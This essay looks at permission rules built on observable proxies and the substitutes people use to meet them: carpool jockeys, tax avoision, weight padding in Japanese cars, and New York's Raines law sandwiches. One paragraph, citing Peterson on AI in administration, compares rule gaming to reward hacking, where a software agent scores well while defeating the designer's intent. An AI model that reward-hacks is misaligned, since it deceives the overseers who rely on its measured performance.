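# Permission rules that depend on an observable proxy, and the substitutes that satisfy them

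## What it means to meet a permission rule without serving its purpose

Many laws ban an activity, tax it, or require extensive paperwork for it, but exempt anyone who can show a particular fact. For example, a restaurant may serve wine if it also serves a meal, and a pharmacist may dispense a controlled drug if a doctor has signed for it. Such provisions are permission rules. The required fact, such as the meal or the signature, is a proxy. An inspector can see it, and it usually accompanies something the rule-maker cares about but cannot see as easily, such as sober customers or a real medical need. That aim is the rule's purpose. People can often supply the proxy without serving the purpose, as bars in 1890s New York did when they put out a sandwich so that they could sell liquor on a Sunday. An object or act used in this way is a substitute. Genuine compliance means meeting the condition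 by doing what it stands for.

A permission rule has the form "no X unless P." California's carpool lane rules closely follow this form: X is driving in the lane, and P, on most routes, is having a second person in the car. Section 21655.5 of the California Vehicle Code (2022) bars drivers from a marked lane except as the posted signs allow, and the signs list the number of people required. According to the state transport department's guide, *High-Occupancy Vehicle Systems*, that number is two on most routes and three on a few, and a driver who ignores it pays at least $490.

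Other rules spare X a burden as long as some marker is absent. For example, a firm might be exempt from inspections while it has fewer than fifty employees. The two forms are logically the same, since the absence of the marker can serve as P, but the firm has to leave something out where the driver had to add something to the car. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) gives an example from farming. When the European Union began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to nuclear radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce plants with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition.

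### Four kinds of car in the carpool lane

Suppose for now that the lane's only purpose is to get cars off a crowded road. Each car either meets the proxy or doesn't, and either serves that purpose or doesn't.

| | Purpose served | Purpose not served |
|---|---|---|
| **Two people in the vehicle** | Two commuters who would each have driven share one car | A driver pays a stranger to sit in the passenger seat |
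| **One person in the vehicle** | A bus driver heads back alone to pick up the next load of passengers | A commuter drives alone in an ordinary car |

Federal law lets the operator of an HOV lane admit public buses carrying only the driver, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Federal-Aid Highway Program Guidance on High Occupancy Vehicle (HOV) Facilities* (2016). Without that exemption, a rule based only on the number of occupants would leave these buses in the congestion they are meant to relieve.

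Lawyers call the mismatches over-inclusion and under-inclusion. A prohibition is over-inclusive where it catches cases that its reason does not reach, and under-inclusive where it misses cases that its reason does reach. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, a paper that summarises his book *Playing by the Rules*, uses the driving age: a minimum of sixteen keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it. The ban on lone drivers is over-inclusive for the empty bus and under-inclusive for the car with the paid stranger. (Described as a permission, the same rule would get the opposite labels, so it helps to stick to the prohibition.)

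DeCew points out in a review of Schauer's book that he sees such gaps as part of having rules at all, not as defects. An official who set a rule aside whenever it misfired would be using it as a rule of thumb and deciding each case on its merits. On Schauer's account, a rule binds only to the extent that officials treat its terms as a reason to act even when those terms give the wrong result.

Schauer also noticed an asymmetry between narrowing a rule and extending it, which matters a good deal for substitutes. If a restaurant has a sign banning dogs, letting in a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, and few people would call that much of an exercise of power. Turning away a customer with a bear extends the rule to an animal the sign doesn't cover. Waving the empty bus through is like admitting the guide dog, while fining a driver who really does have two people in the car is like excluding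 the bear. That driver can fairly reply that she did what the sign required. Schauer warns that the asymmetry depends on a particular view of whether it is worse for officials to use power wrongly or to hold back wrongly.

### Substitutes, fakes and lucky fits

The clearest example of a substitute comes from Jakarta, which in 1992 began closing its main business streets at rush hour to private cars with fewer than three people inside. Professional passengers, known as jockeys, stood near the entry points and rode along for about $1.20 a trip. Hanna, Kreindler and Olken (2017), in *Citywide Effects of High-Occupancy Vehicle Restrictions*, report that a driver who was two people short could hire a mother with a child. Jockeys brought cars up to the required number of people without taking any cars off the road.

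Traffic data suggest that the rule still reduced congestion, though many residents thought the jockeys had made it useless. After the city dropped the rule in April 2016, Hanna and colleagues tracked driving times through Google Maps. Delays rose from 2.1 to 3.1 minutes per kilometre in the morning peak and from 2.8 to 5.3 in the evening, and traffic got worse even on roads the city had never restricted. Their direct readings from before the change cover only a few days, but Google's predictions of normal traffic, which draw on much longer records, gave nearly the same baseline. Hiring a jockey apparently cost enough to keep many cars away. The study can't show how much better the rule would have worked without jockeys, because it compares the rule with jockeys to no rule at all.

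A driver who uses a fake passenger in a carpool lane breaks the rule rather than meeting it. In 2024 a California Highway Patrol officer in Santa Fe Springs stopped a car with a mannequin in the passenger seat, wearing a goatee, sunglasses and a seat belt, as pictured in the Los Angeles Times' *Carpool lane driver in Santa Fe Springs caught with mannequin* (2024). The rule required a second person and there was none, so this was evasion, which officers can catch by looking more closely. Police treat driving with a prop as driving alone, according to Carscoops' *Driver Invents A New Passenger For Carpooling, But CHP Was No Dummy*, about a motorist who used a jacket. A jockey, a real passenger hired to meet the rule, is harder to deal with because a closer look would only confirm that the car has a second person in it.

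A permission rule can do badly without anybody gaming it, because some people meet the condition without having arranged anything. A parent driving a six-year-old to school has two people in the car, but the child was never going to drive. The purpose goes unserved, as it does with the jockey, though the parent didn't bring the child along to get the lane. Such cases may be most of the traffic. The Reason Foundation's *HOV lanes have failed to reduce traffic congestion or emissions* puts relatives travelling together and school runs at up to three-quarters of lawful users, though that is an advocacy group's upper figure. *HOV Lanes and VMT*, from the state's transportation department, Caltrans, calls new carpools unlikely in many cases, and the department generally expects a new carpool lane to generate about as much driving as an ordinary one.

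Some cases fall between a substitute and genuine compliance. In the Washington area in the 1970s, lone drivers began picking up people from bus queues to reach the number of occupants the carpool lane required. CBSM's *Casual Carpooling in DC* traces this practice, known locally as "slugging". Like a jockey, the passenger was a means of meeting the rule, but she was also a commuter making her own trip. She would otherwise have taken the bus, so her ride filled an empty seat without taking a car off the road. Picking her up therefore served the lane's purpose if that purpose was to fill seats, but was a substitute if it was to remove cars.

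A driver can also give up the activity by leaving the car at home, which neither meets the condition nor breaks the rule. This seems to have been a large part of the rule's benefit in Jakarta, since Hanna and colleagues think the simplest explanation for the jams after the rule ended is that more people started to drive. Elsewhere, giving up can be an outcome the rule-maker wanted to avoid, as when a safety condition on a useful service leads its providers to close.

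### Avoidance, evasion and avoision

Tax lawyers distinguish avoidance, which means lawfully arranging one's affairs to owe less, from evasion, which means breaking the law and hiding it. Conduct between the two, which keeps to a law's words but defeats its intent, is called avoision. The term goes back at least to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Tax avoision* (1979), a collection whose economists saw no economic difference between avoidance and evasion, according to Private Client Tax's *Tax Avoidance*. Yew and colleagues, writing about the EU's AI Act, apply three tests, all of which the hired jockey meets: the conduct satisfies the letter of the law, it runs against the intent in some way, and it is more advantageous than compliance.

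The line between avoision and plain violation depends on how one reads the condition. In October 2012 the highway patrol pulled over Jonathan Frieman of San Rafael in a carpool lane. He had no human passenger, and he handed the officer a set of incorporation papers from the next seat. His lawyer argued that California's vehicle code defines "person" to include corporations, and the signs called for two or more persons, according to Autoblog's *Corporations are not people in carpool lanes* (2013). On that reading, Frieman had met the rule. The traffic referee, Frank Drago, found him guilty, replying that a sheaf of papers on the front seat "does not relieve traffic congestion", as the ABA Journal's *A Corporation Is Not a Person for Car Pool Lane Purposes* quotes him. *Are Corporations Really People?* reports that an appeal failed the following August. On Drago's reading, the papers never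 counted as a second person for the purposes of the lane, so Frieman had driven alone.

Two Orange County judges split over a similar question in 1987. One acquitted a pregnant driver, but later that year Robert Harris ruled that Diane Correll, who was eight months pregnant, had violated "the spirit of the law". The Los Angeles Times' *Unborn Child May Be a Person, but Not a Passenger, Judge Rules* reports that Correll asked Harris whether she would have got a ticket with a carload of children. A carload of children relieves no congestion either, and an appeal to spirit or common sense does not explain why the carpool lane is open to them. A narrower reading of the rule could have decided the case against her without considering its purpose. Caltrans now counts as an occupant any person who takes up a seat belt, which an unborn child does not.

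Legislatures can move the boundary too. OUPblog (2017) describes how recent British legislation outlawed "abusive" tax avoidance, the kind with no commercial justification. Schemes that had been avoision became illegal, although the schemes themselves had not changed.

Most lawyers attribute avoision to the mismatch in the table above. A rule's wording never matches its purpose exactly, and clever people exploit the difference. Leo Katz, the law professor whose book *Ill-Gotten Gains* (1996) treated avoision as a general puzzle, thinks this explains far less than people suppose. In his Volokh Conspiracy blog post *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, he gives examples of loopholes that careless drafting can't explain. Devout believers get around a ban on interest by selling an object to the lender and agreeing to buy it back for more, and they surely don't think God worded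 the commandment badly. Katz would rather mislead someone than lie to him, though no legislature wrote the rule against deceit. His essay *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010) compares the lawyer to a shrewd parliamentarian who gets the result he wants by managing the agenda.

Katz and the economist Alvaro Sandroni later formalized the comparison in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (2022), which treats a legal system as a function L that picks out the lawful options from whatever set a person faces. Suppose robbers order someone to help with a bank raid.

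- If the alternative is severe pain, the law excuses helping, so L{help, pain} = {help, pain}.
- If the alternative is the loss of a treasured manuscript, it does not, so L{help, manuscript} = {manuscript}.
- Between pain and the manuscript the victim may choose freely, so L{pain, manuscript} = {pain, manuscript}.

No single ranking of outcomes yields these answers, because helping would have to tie with pain, and pain with losing the manuscript, while losing the manuscript ranked above helping. Katz and Sandroni, restating a result of Amartya Sen's, show that any system without such a ranking is open to manipulation: a person can make an unlawful option lawful by adding or removing other options. Helping is a crime when all three options are available, but it becomes lawful if sacrificing the manuscript is no longer possible. They argue that every reasonable legal system is open to this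 kind of manipulation.

The theorem isn't needed to explain the carpool lane loophole. A jockey works because the rule is based on the number of people in a car, which is only a rough guide to traffic, and Katz plays down this kind of mismatch. His argument does cast doubt on whether better wording would close every loophole. He goes further and holds that the right form can clear a person morally as well as legally. In one of his stories, an actress named Mildred wants to keep her rival out of an audition. Threatening to reveal the rival's affair would be blackmail, so Mildred mails a letter about it to the rival's husband, times it to arrive during the audition, and tells the rival. In his review of Katz's book *Ill-Gotten Gains*, which has the same title, Alexander considers the book important but its moral claim wrong.

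### Knowing the purpose

We can identify a substitute only if we know what the rule was for. The first place to look is the text, and California's carpool statute lists its aims as relieving congestion and encouraging carpooling to save fuel and cut pollution. A rule's exceptions and conditions give further evidence of its purpose, but here that evidence conflicts. Until the end of September 2025, federal law let states admit low-emission cars with a lone driver, which reduces pollution but not congestion. Yet the FHWA guidance requires operators to act, by restricting those cars if necessary, when a lane on a faster road fails to maintain an average of 45 miles per hour for 90 percent of the time at peak hours, so speed seems to have ranked above clean air. California also admits marked vans carrying blood, which serves none of the stated aims. Schauer observes that a purpose can itself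 serve a further purpose. The driving age exists to ensure that drivers are responsible, and responsible driving is itself a means to an end, so two judges who both look to purpose can disagree about which purpose to apply.

### Goodhart's law, with lawyers

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The usual short version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

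A legal permission adds a yes-or-no line. A manager chasing a target usually gains a little from each small improvement, but a driver gains nothing until the passenger requirement is met, so the effort goes into finding the easiest thing that will count as a passenger. People looking for such substitutes may also have lawyers, and Katz and Sandroni remark that a lawyer who failed to recommend such manoeuvres would often be guilty of malpractice. A judge can reread the rule afterwards and decide that the substitute never counted, but that power is awkward to use against people who relied on the earlier reading. Harris evidently felt this too. He found Correll in violation but suspended her $52 fine, because publicity about the earlier acquittal had led her to believe that she could use the lane.

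## Why rule-makers use proxies, and when a substitute pays

A legislature could avoid proxies by writing its purpose into the law. If it opened the carpool lane to "vehicles that relieve congestion", a car carrying a jockey wouldn't qualify. But drivers would have to guess whether they qualified, and a roadside officer couldn't tell either. Lawyers call an open-ended command like this a "standard", and a command that specifies the deciding fact in advance a "rule".

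Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, compares ways of writing a rule, using the example of a regulation that then barred anyone over sixty from flying a commercial airliner. Suppose the aim is to retire pilots once the risk of an accident outweighs the cost of replacing them. The regulator could set an age limit of sixty, ban anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk", or publish tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and many other factors. Diver compares the three on transparency (whether everyone reads the words the same way), accessibility (how easily people can apply them) and congruence (how well the results match the aim). The age limit is clear, but it grounds many safe pilots and may keep some dangerous ones in the air. "Unreasonable risk" looks closest to the aim, but two examiners could interpret it differently. The tables might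 sort pilots accurately, but they might be too hard to use. Exceptions don't help much, because the regulator then has to define who deserves one, and one of Diver's mock definitions is a pilot over sixty who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes.

A proxy can fit its purpose badly and still be hard to game. Age is a crude guide to how safe a pilot is, but pilots can't change their age, whereas they could train for the fitness test without becoming any safer in the cockpit.

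The case for a crude proxy gets stronger as the number of decisions rises. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, observes that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more each time someone interprets or applies them. A rule is drafted once, so it can cost less overall where thousands of people face the same question. Among four federal agencies whose fines Diver studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the most cases and the most transparent penalty standard. Diver expects licensing standards to be vaguer than outright prohibitions, because officials use them to predict how an applicant will behave, but he makes an exception for high-volume licences such as driver's licences.

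Predictability also helps the people under the rule, who Kaplow argues are more likely to follow a law if they can easily work out what it means for their plans. A fixed condition also leaves officials less room for favouritism. Diver opens with an Oregon court that stopped a liquor board from refusing any more licences until it had written rules to clarify a vague "public interest" test. In the 1970s ACUS, the federal body that advises American agencies on procedure, urged securities, immigration and parole officials to take similar steps. Schauer observes that a rule binds officials even when it gives the wrong answer, which protects applicants.

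An applicant who can predict what will pass can also look for the easiest thing that will. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) describes this danger in governments that use language models for administrative decisions. To make those decisions defensible, agencies need fixed criteria and records, but insiders can use these to learn what passes review and what gets flagged. In Peterson's model, once the system deters blatant violations, further standardization can make abuse more likely, because a new government with bad intentions can learn where the boundary lies. The argument is theoretical. Peterson compares the problem to reward hacking, in which a software agent scores well on a formal measure while defeating the designer's intent.

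### The arithmetic of a substitute

Let v be the value of the activity to a regulated person and g the cost of complying genuinely. A substitute costs her s. With probability q an official or a court rejects it, and she then loses the activity and pays a penalty F. Assume that she cares only about the average result, that she has to pay s either way, and that nobody rejects genuine compliance. Her options are worth:

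- v − g if she complies genuinely
- (1 − q)v − s − qF if she uses the substitute
- 0 if she gives up the activity

The substitute is better for her than genuine compliance when the second amount exceeds the first, which simplifies to s + q(v + F) < g. The left-hand side is the substitute's expected cost, which is what she pays for it plus the probability of rejection times everything she would then lose.

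People who can't comply genuinely, or for whom doing so would cost more than v, choose between the substitute and giving up. They use the substitute when (1 − q)v > s + qF.

With the invented values v = 100, g = 40, s = 5 and F = 50, the first condition holds when q is below 35/150, or about 23%, and the second when q is below 95/150, or about 63%.

| Chance of rejection | Person who can comply for 40 | Person who cannot comply |
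|---|---|---|
| Below 23% | Uses the substitute | Uses the substitute |
| 23% to 63% | Complies genuinely | Uses the substitute |
| Above 63% | Complies genuinely | Gives up the activity |

If an agency raised the rejection rate from 10% to 30%, everyone in the middle column would switch from the substitute to genuine compliance. People in the right-hand column would keep using the substitute because they have no genuine way to comply. An agency that still saw many substitutes after a crackdown might therefore wrongly conclude that the crackdown had failed. The remaining users would leave only once the rate passed 63%, and whether their departure counts as a success depends on the rule.

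The remedies affect the two groups differently. Raising the penalty to 200 lowers the limits to about 12% and 32%. Raising the cost of the substitute by 20 brings them to 10% and 50%. Cutting the cost of genuine compliance by 20 also brings the first limit to 10%, but it leaves the second at 63% because it doesn't help people who can't comply.

Here q is the chance of getting caught with an outright fake, or the chance that someone in authority decides a true substitute doesn't count. Jakarta's police presumably had no grounds for rejecting a jockey, so q was close to zero, and a driver only had to weigh the jockey's fee against the trouble of finding real fellow commuters. A mannequin may cost nothing, but with California's minimum fine of $490, a driver who values the lane at a hypothetical $10 a trip gains from using one only if officers catch her on fewer than one trip in fifty.

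A vague standard tends to raise q, but it also tends to raise the chance that officials reject genuine compliance. If that chance is r, the first condition becomes s + (q − r)(v + F) < g, and with r at 10% the lower limit on q rises from 23% to 33%. Rejections make genuine compliance more attractive only if officials reject substitutes more often than the real thing, which haphazard rejection does not achieve.

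### When a proxy sorts people

Some proxies work even if nobody rejects substitutes, because the people who serve the purpose can meet them at lower cost than others can. The economist Michael Spence gave the standard account in 1973. Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* that, in their setting, the rule-maker can tell everyone apart if each further step in the observable action costs less for the people the rule-maker wants to reward. For a yes-or-no rule, meeting the proxy has to cost less than v for those who serve the purpose and more than v for those who don't. A cost difference alone isn't enough, since everybody will meet a condition that costs almost nothing.

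In the worked example, genuine compliance costs 40 and the substitute costs 5, so only rejections can separate people who genuinely comply from those who use the substitute. The separation is complete once the substitute's full price exceeds v, which requires q to be above 63%, the same upper limit as before.

Sorting gets harder when people differ in more than one respect. In *Muddled Information* (2019), Frankel and Kartik give each person two traits. Her natural action is what she would do if nobody were judging her, and her gaming ability determines how easily she can push her action above that level. An observer sees only the action, so a high one may reflect either trait. Their main result is that as the stakes rise, or as manipulation gets easier, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. For example, according to *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), a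 consumer can improve her credit score by spreading her spending over several cards, without becoming less likely to default. Frankel and Kartik add that showing the action to more observers can leave the existing ones worse informed. If landlords began to check credit scores, for instance, lenders might learn less from the scores.

Their paper on manipulable data uses this to advise whoever sets the rule. A person's observed action is x = η + mβγ, where η is her natural action, γ her gaming ability, m the ease of manipulation, and β how strongly the reward depends on x. Suppose, with invented numbers and m = 1, that two websites compete for a search ranking. One has a true relevance of 10 and never games the ranking, while its rival has a true relevance of 6 and a gaming ability of 6. The rival's observed relevance is 9.6 when β = 0.6, still below 10, but rises to 10.2 when β = 0.7, which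 puts it ahead.

Frankel and Kartik prove that a designer should make the reward less sensitive to data people can game than the data seem to justify. In their illustration, a designer who keeps updating the rule to fit people's latest behaviour settles at a sensitivity of 0.7, although 0.6 would give more accurate results. At 0.6 people game less, so the data become more reliable and raising the sensitivity to 0.75 seems justified. The designer therefore has to commit in advance to staying at 0.6.

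The proof assumes a reward that rises in a straight line, a designer who cares only about accuracy, and effort that is pure gaming. If some of the effort is productive, the best rule is steeper, according to Frankel and Kartik's slides on the paper (2020). A permission rule is a step rather than a line, so the nearest equivalent to a weaker reward is a smaller privilege. In the worked example, halving v to 50 lowers the upper limit from 63% to 45%, so people who can't comply give up sooner. But it also raises the lower limit from 23% to 35%, because people who could comply have less to lose if somebody rejects their substitute.

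### Rules that reward real improvement

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) consider people who can either game a measure or improve what it is meant to measure. In their model, a person divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions. The evaluator can't see the actions, so it has to base its score on observable features that rise with effort.

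The paper's main example is a teacher who sees a test score and a homework score. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test score, and copying answers raises only the homework score. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each score, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. Each shortcut raises its own score faster than studying does, but matching an hour of studying on both scores takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. The teacher can therefore make studying the best choice by balancing the weights on the two scores. If points rise in proportion to effort, any weight on the test between one-third and two-thirds works. If studying added only 1 point to each score, the two shortcuts together would take 40 minutes, and no grading scheme that rewards higher scores could get the student to study.

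The general theorem follows the same reasoning. An evaluator can induce a given mix of efforts only if no other mix takes less total effort and does at least as well on every feature. When this holds, scoring the person on a weighted sum of the features is enough to induce the mix. This assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features, and that the person cares only about the score and chooses perfectly.

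This is a problem for a rule with a single proxy, because people will supply the proxy in whatever way is cheapest. Adding a second condition helps if genuine compliance meets both at once and each substitute meets only one. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of a restaurant on a review site that ranks by ratings and number of visitors. The owner could pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food raises both ratings and visitor numbers. The second condition must still be expensive to fake. If each substitute costs 5 and genuine compliance costs 40, faking both conditions costs only 10.

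People in this model always want a higher score, but a driver who already has one passenger gains nothing in the carpool lane by adding a second. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) applies the analysis to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who don't fully know the rule.

### Heavier cars in Japan

Japan has had fuel-economy standards since 1979. The target falls in steps as a car's weight rises, so heavier cars are allowed to use more fuel. Under the schedule that applied until 2008, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for a car at 1,520. Weight serves as a proxy for how hard a target is to meet, because a uniform target would be much harder for a large car, but a carmaker can also add weight to get a lower target.

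Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for added weight in government data on all new vehicles sold from 2001 to 2013, which covered about 1,100 to 1,700 configurations a year. If the steps had no influence on design, the number of configurations should change smoothly with weight. They counted configurations in 10-kilogram bins, fitted a smooth curve to the bins away from the steps, and compared it with the counts at the steps. At 1,520 kilograms they found about 285 more than the curve predicted, or 3.75 times the expected number. When the government introduced a new schedule in 2009, the clusters moved to the new steps, so buyers' preferences for particular weights are unlikely to explain them.

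They estimate that carmakers added an average of 110 kilograms, roughly a tenth of the vehicle's weight, to about 10% of vehicles. The 110-kilogram figure assumes that the extra vehicles at each step came from the weight class just below, so it understates the change if some vehicles jumped two classes. Because the data don't include sales, the 10% refers to vehicle configurations, and the share among cars on the road could be higher or lower.

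A subsidy introduced in 2009 provided a second test. It gave buyers about $1,000 for any model that met the new target for its weight. Ito and Sallee followed 675 models from 2008 to 2012 and found that most ordinary cars that came to qualify had become both heavier and more efficient. Kei-cars, which are very small, had a nearly flat target, so extra weight did little to help them qualify. Most of those that came to qualify had become slightly lighter. Kei-cars may differ in other ways, such as having buyers who care more about fuel economy, but the contrast is what one would expect if the steps caused the weight gain.

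The added weight works against the standard because heavier cars burn more fuel, and it also makes cars more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee roughly estimate the cost of the extra deaths at about $1 billion a year, which corresponds to around a hundred lives over the lifetime of each year's new cars.

### Is some gaming a fair price?

A regulator might accept all this and still defend the rule. Anyone can check a car's weight, so the rule is easy to apply, and it spares large cars an impossible target. Those benefits could justify tolerating some padding. Jakarta's passenger rule kept traffic down despite the jockeys, which suggests that a rule can be well worth having even when people game it.

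Ito and Sallee's own simulations partly support this defence. They compared three policies that would save the same amount of fuel on average. The weight-based standard cost $1,843 per car, of which a little under 30% came from the added weight. A uniform standard that every car had to meet gave no reason to add weight. It cost $3,590 per car, because some cars needed drastic changes while others needed none. These figures leave out deaths in crashes, which Ito and Sallee's rough calculation implies would cost about $18 per added kilogram. The average gain of 33 kilograms would then add some $600 per car, and the weight-based standard would still be much cheaper.

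The third policy, a uniform standard with trading, cost only $731. It lets carmakers that beat the target sell credits to those that miss it. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports a smaller gap from the published version of the study, in which the weight-based rule cost twice as much as the uniform standard with trading. The simulation also favors the weight-based rule because it requires every car to meet its own target. The actual Japanese standard lets each firm average across its fleet, which already provides some of the benefit of trading.

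Tolerating gaming was therefore reasonable when the alternative was a rigid uniform rule, but not once trading was an option. American carmakers have been able to trade credits since 2012, yet their targets were still looser for cars with a larger footprint, the area of the rectangle between the tyres. According to Ito and Sallee, some people argue that regulators chose footprint to favour Detroit's manufacturers, who have an advantage in large vehicles. If so, ease of checking had little to do with why the rule left room for gaming.

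## Sandwiches served so that liquor could be sold

In March 1896 the New York legislature passed a liquor tax law, now called the Raines law after its author, State Senator John Raines. It raised the cost of licences, raised the drinking age from sixteen to eighteen, and banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Most men worked six days a week, so Sunday was their free day for drinking. Hotels could still serve liquor to guests on Sundays, with a meal or in the guest's room. To count as a hotel, a building needed at least ten bedrooms for lodgers, not counting those used by the keeper's family and servants.

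The exemption depended on two proxies, the bedrooms and the meal, and a saloon could supply both. Owners divided spare space into small, barely furnished rooms, applied for a hotel licence, and served a sandwich with the drinks. Brooklyn, then a separate city, reportedly went from 13 registered hotels to 800 in six months, and VinePair puts New York City's total at more than 1,500 within a year. Both numbers come from modern popular accounts and may be rough, but people at the time did notice the hotels. In *The Long Day* (1905), an account of life as a working girl in New York, Dorothy Richardson described a "gaudy saloon" on each corner of her block of Fourteenth Street, with a Raines law hotel above it.

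### Bricks, rubber and corned beef

The best-known story about the sandwiches comes from the journalist Jacob Riis, in *The Battle with the Slum* (1902). He wrote that saloonkeepers mocked the law by setting out a brick between two pieces of bread. He also described a customer who got into a quarrel by trying to eat a sandwich served only for show. The police gave the sandwich back to the bartender and arrested nobody.

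Later accounts make the brick sandwich sound routine. According to the legal writer James Morton, the meal was often a brick sandwich that mouldered on the table for weeks. The American history website Bunk mentions rubber sandwiches, and others that staff moved from table to table for a week or more. It also quotes Eugene O'Neill, whose play *The Iceman Cometh* is set in such a saloon, describing the sandwich as a "desiccated ruin of dust-laden bread and mummified ham or cheese".

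The sandwiches in court records contain ham, chicken, cheese or corned beef, and cost the customer between five and twenty cents. The rulings described below don't mention bricks or rubber, but they lend some support to the stories of reuse, because in several cases the waiter took the food away untouched.

A sandwich that went back to the kitchen cost the saloon almost nothing, and one that the customer paid for made a profit. The keeper therefore had to weigh only the chance of rejection and what he stood to lose. In 1900, one Manhattan keeper risked the $800 he had paid for a year's licence and the $1,600 bond he had posted. The main danger was the state excise department, whose special agents went into bars on Sundays, ordered drinks and later testified about what came with them. The city police posed little threat because saloon owners paid them large bribes to stay open.

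### Who counted as a guest

The legislature had anticipated some of this. As amended in 1897, the law defined a guest as someone who took a room in good faith, or who came to the hotel during regular meal hours to get a meal and in good faith ordered and received one. Once the state had proved a Sunday sale, the hotelkeeper had to prove that the buyer was a guest. The written condition already included good faith, so the judges did not need to appeal to the spirit of the law as the judge in the pregnant driver's case did. They disagreed about how a hotelkeeper was supposed to recognise good faith.

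The easiest cases were those in which nobody had asked for food. In *In re Lyman* (1899), Truax ruled against a saloonkeeper based on testimony from the saloonkeeper's own waiter. Even if the waiter was telling the truth, the customers hadn't ordered or paid for the sandwiches he put beside their drinks and then removed. In *People v. Mueller*, from the same year, the trial judge let the jury decide whether a sandwich or a cracker was a meal. The jury convicted the seller, and the Appellate Division, New York's intermediate court of appeal, upheld the conviction.

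In *Matter of Schuyler* (1901), the Appellate Division considered whether serving real food would have made Sunday liquor sales legal. The keeper ran a bar on upper Broadway with a dance floor under a tent. Two witnesses bought beer there on a Sunday in May 1900 and said that no food came with it. The keeper said that everyone who bought a Sunday drink had to take a sandwich. He lost mainly because he hadn't shown that the place was a hotel. But Hatch, who wrote the opinion, added that even if it had been a hotel and a real sandwich had come with every drink, the sandwiches would still have been "a mere pretext to evade the law" because the customers hadn't come for a meal.

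A year later Adell Hartman's hotel won its case even though nobody ate the steak it had cooked. Five excise agents had walked into the barroom, and the staff sent them out to the veranda. Someone ordered a double porterhouse for the party, and the whisky came while the steak was cooking. The party left before the steak was ready, so it went back to the kitchen and the waiter got his money back. The agents denied ordering it, but admitted that someone who seemed to be with them might have. The New York Appellate Division (1902) upheld the decision to let Hartman keep the licence, since nothing suggested that the manager had taken the order in bad faith. Hartman's customers got less food than Hatch had been willing to assume in *Schuyler*, where the sandwich at least reached the table, but the hotel won because its staff had good reason to think they were cooking somebody's dinner.

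### The Young certificate

In *Cullinan v. Young*, Garretson (1903) revoked the licence of Axel Young, a Brooklyn hotelkeeper. Two agents had ordered whisky at the hotel without mentioning food, and the waiter, after consulting Young, urged sandwiches on them. Garretson reasoned that the statute let a hotel sell liquor with meals, but Young had instead sold meals with liquor. He called the sandwiches a "mere subterfuge".

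Young appealed, and the 1904 opinion, in volume 93 of the *New York Appellate Division Reports*, was much friendlier to hotelkeepers. The judges had no doubt that a sandwich and a whisky could sometimes be a meal. A hotelkeeper had no duty to "inquire diligently into the motives" of his customers. Unless he knew otherwise, he could assume that a customer who ordered a sandwich wanted to eat it, and a single sandwich counted as a meal if that was all the customer wanted.

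They reasoned in part that the Raines law was a revenue measure and so deserved a liberal reading, especially when a keeper could lose his licence for a breach. Hatch and Garretson saw the law's purpose differently. A hotel that had paid its fee and served a sandwich did little harm if the legislature mainly wanted to raise money from the liquor trade, but it defeated the law's purpose if the legislature wanted saloons shut on Sundays.

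Later judges cited the 1904 opinion for different purposes. The New York Appellate Division's *Cullinan v. Benson* (1905) relied on it together with *Schuyler*, as if the two agreed. In *People v. Friedman*, Laughlin used it to help a delicatessen owner whom police had charged with selling cooked ham and sturgeon on a Sunday afternoon in November 1912. Another New York law let shops sell meals on Sundays but restricted other food. Laughlin read the liquor cases as settling that a sandwich, a bowl of soup or a plate of beans was a meal if it satisfied the person eating it, and the court threw out the conviction.

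These uses of the case aren't necessarily inconsistent. The 1904 judges accepted almost any food as a meal, but they protected only a keeper who didn't know the customer had no wish to eat it, so the customer's behaviour at the table mattered more than the sandwich.

In *Cullinan v. O'Connor* (1905), excise agents visiting as customers told the staff that they wanted liquor and didn't want a meal. Each time they ordered, the waiter insisted, as a formality, on some trifling food, which then left the table "undesired and untasted". A jury sided with O'Connor, but Hiscock, writing for the Appellate Division, ordered a new trial. He held that a guest's primary purpose in coming had to be a meal, with the liquor secondary.

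Applied literally, that test would also rule out some real meals. A man who went to a hotel chiefly for its wine cellar and ate a full dinner would fail it, although nothing he did looks like a trick. This problem didn't arise with the agents in the reported cases, because they hadn't wanted dinner at all.

### Four whiskies and four sandwiches

The fullest argument about what a hotelkeeper can know came in *In re the Petition of Clement*, a case about a hotel at 299 Seventh Avenue in Manhattan. According to the evidence set out by Ingraham (1907), agents visited twice in June 1906 and sat in a room behind the bar. They said that on the first visit they ordered whisky and beer and no food. The room had about nine tables and no knives or forks, and each table had one plate with something edible on it, which at the agents' table was scraps of bread.

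A week later four agents asked for whisky. When the waiter asked what they would have to eat, they ordered nothing. He told them they had to order something, so one of them told him to bring anything. He brought four whiskies and four sandwiches. They paid 70 cents for the whiskies and 20 cents for the sandwiches, which they left where he had put them.

The hotel's witnesses, however, said that on both occasions the agents had asked for corned beef sandwiches before ordering any drinks, and that on the first visit the sandwiches had arrived before the liquor. The state conceded that the building met the legal requirements for a hotel, so the only issue was whether the agents had been guests. A lower court had ruled for the hotel, but the Appellate Division reversed that decision by four votes to one.

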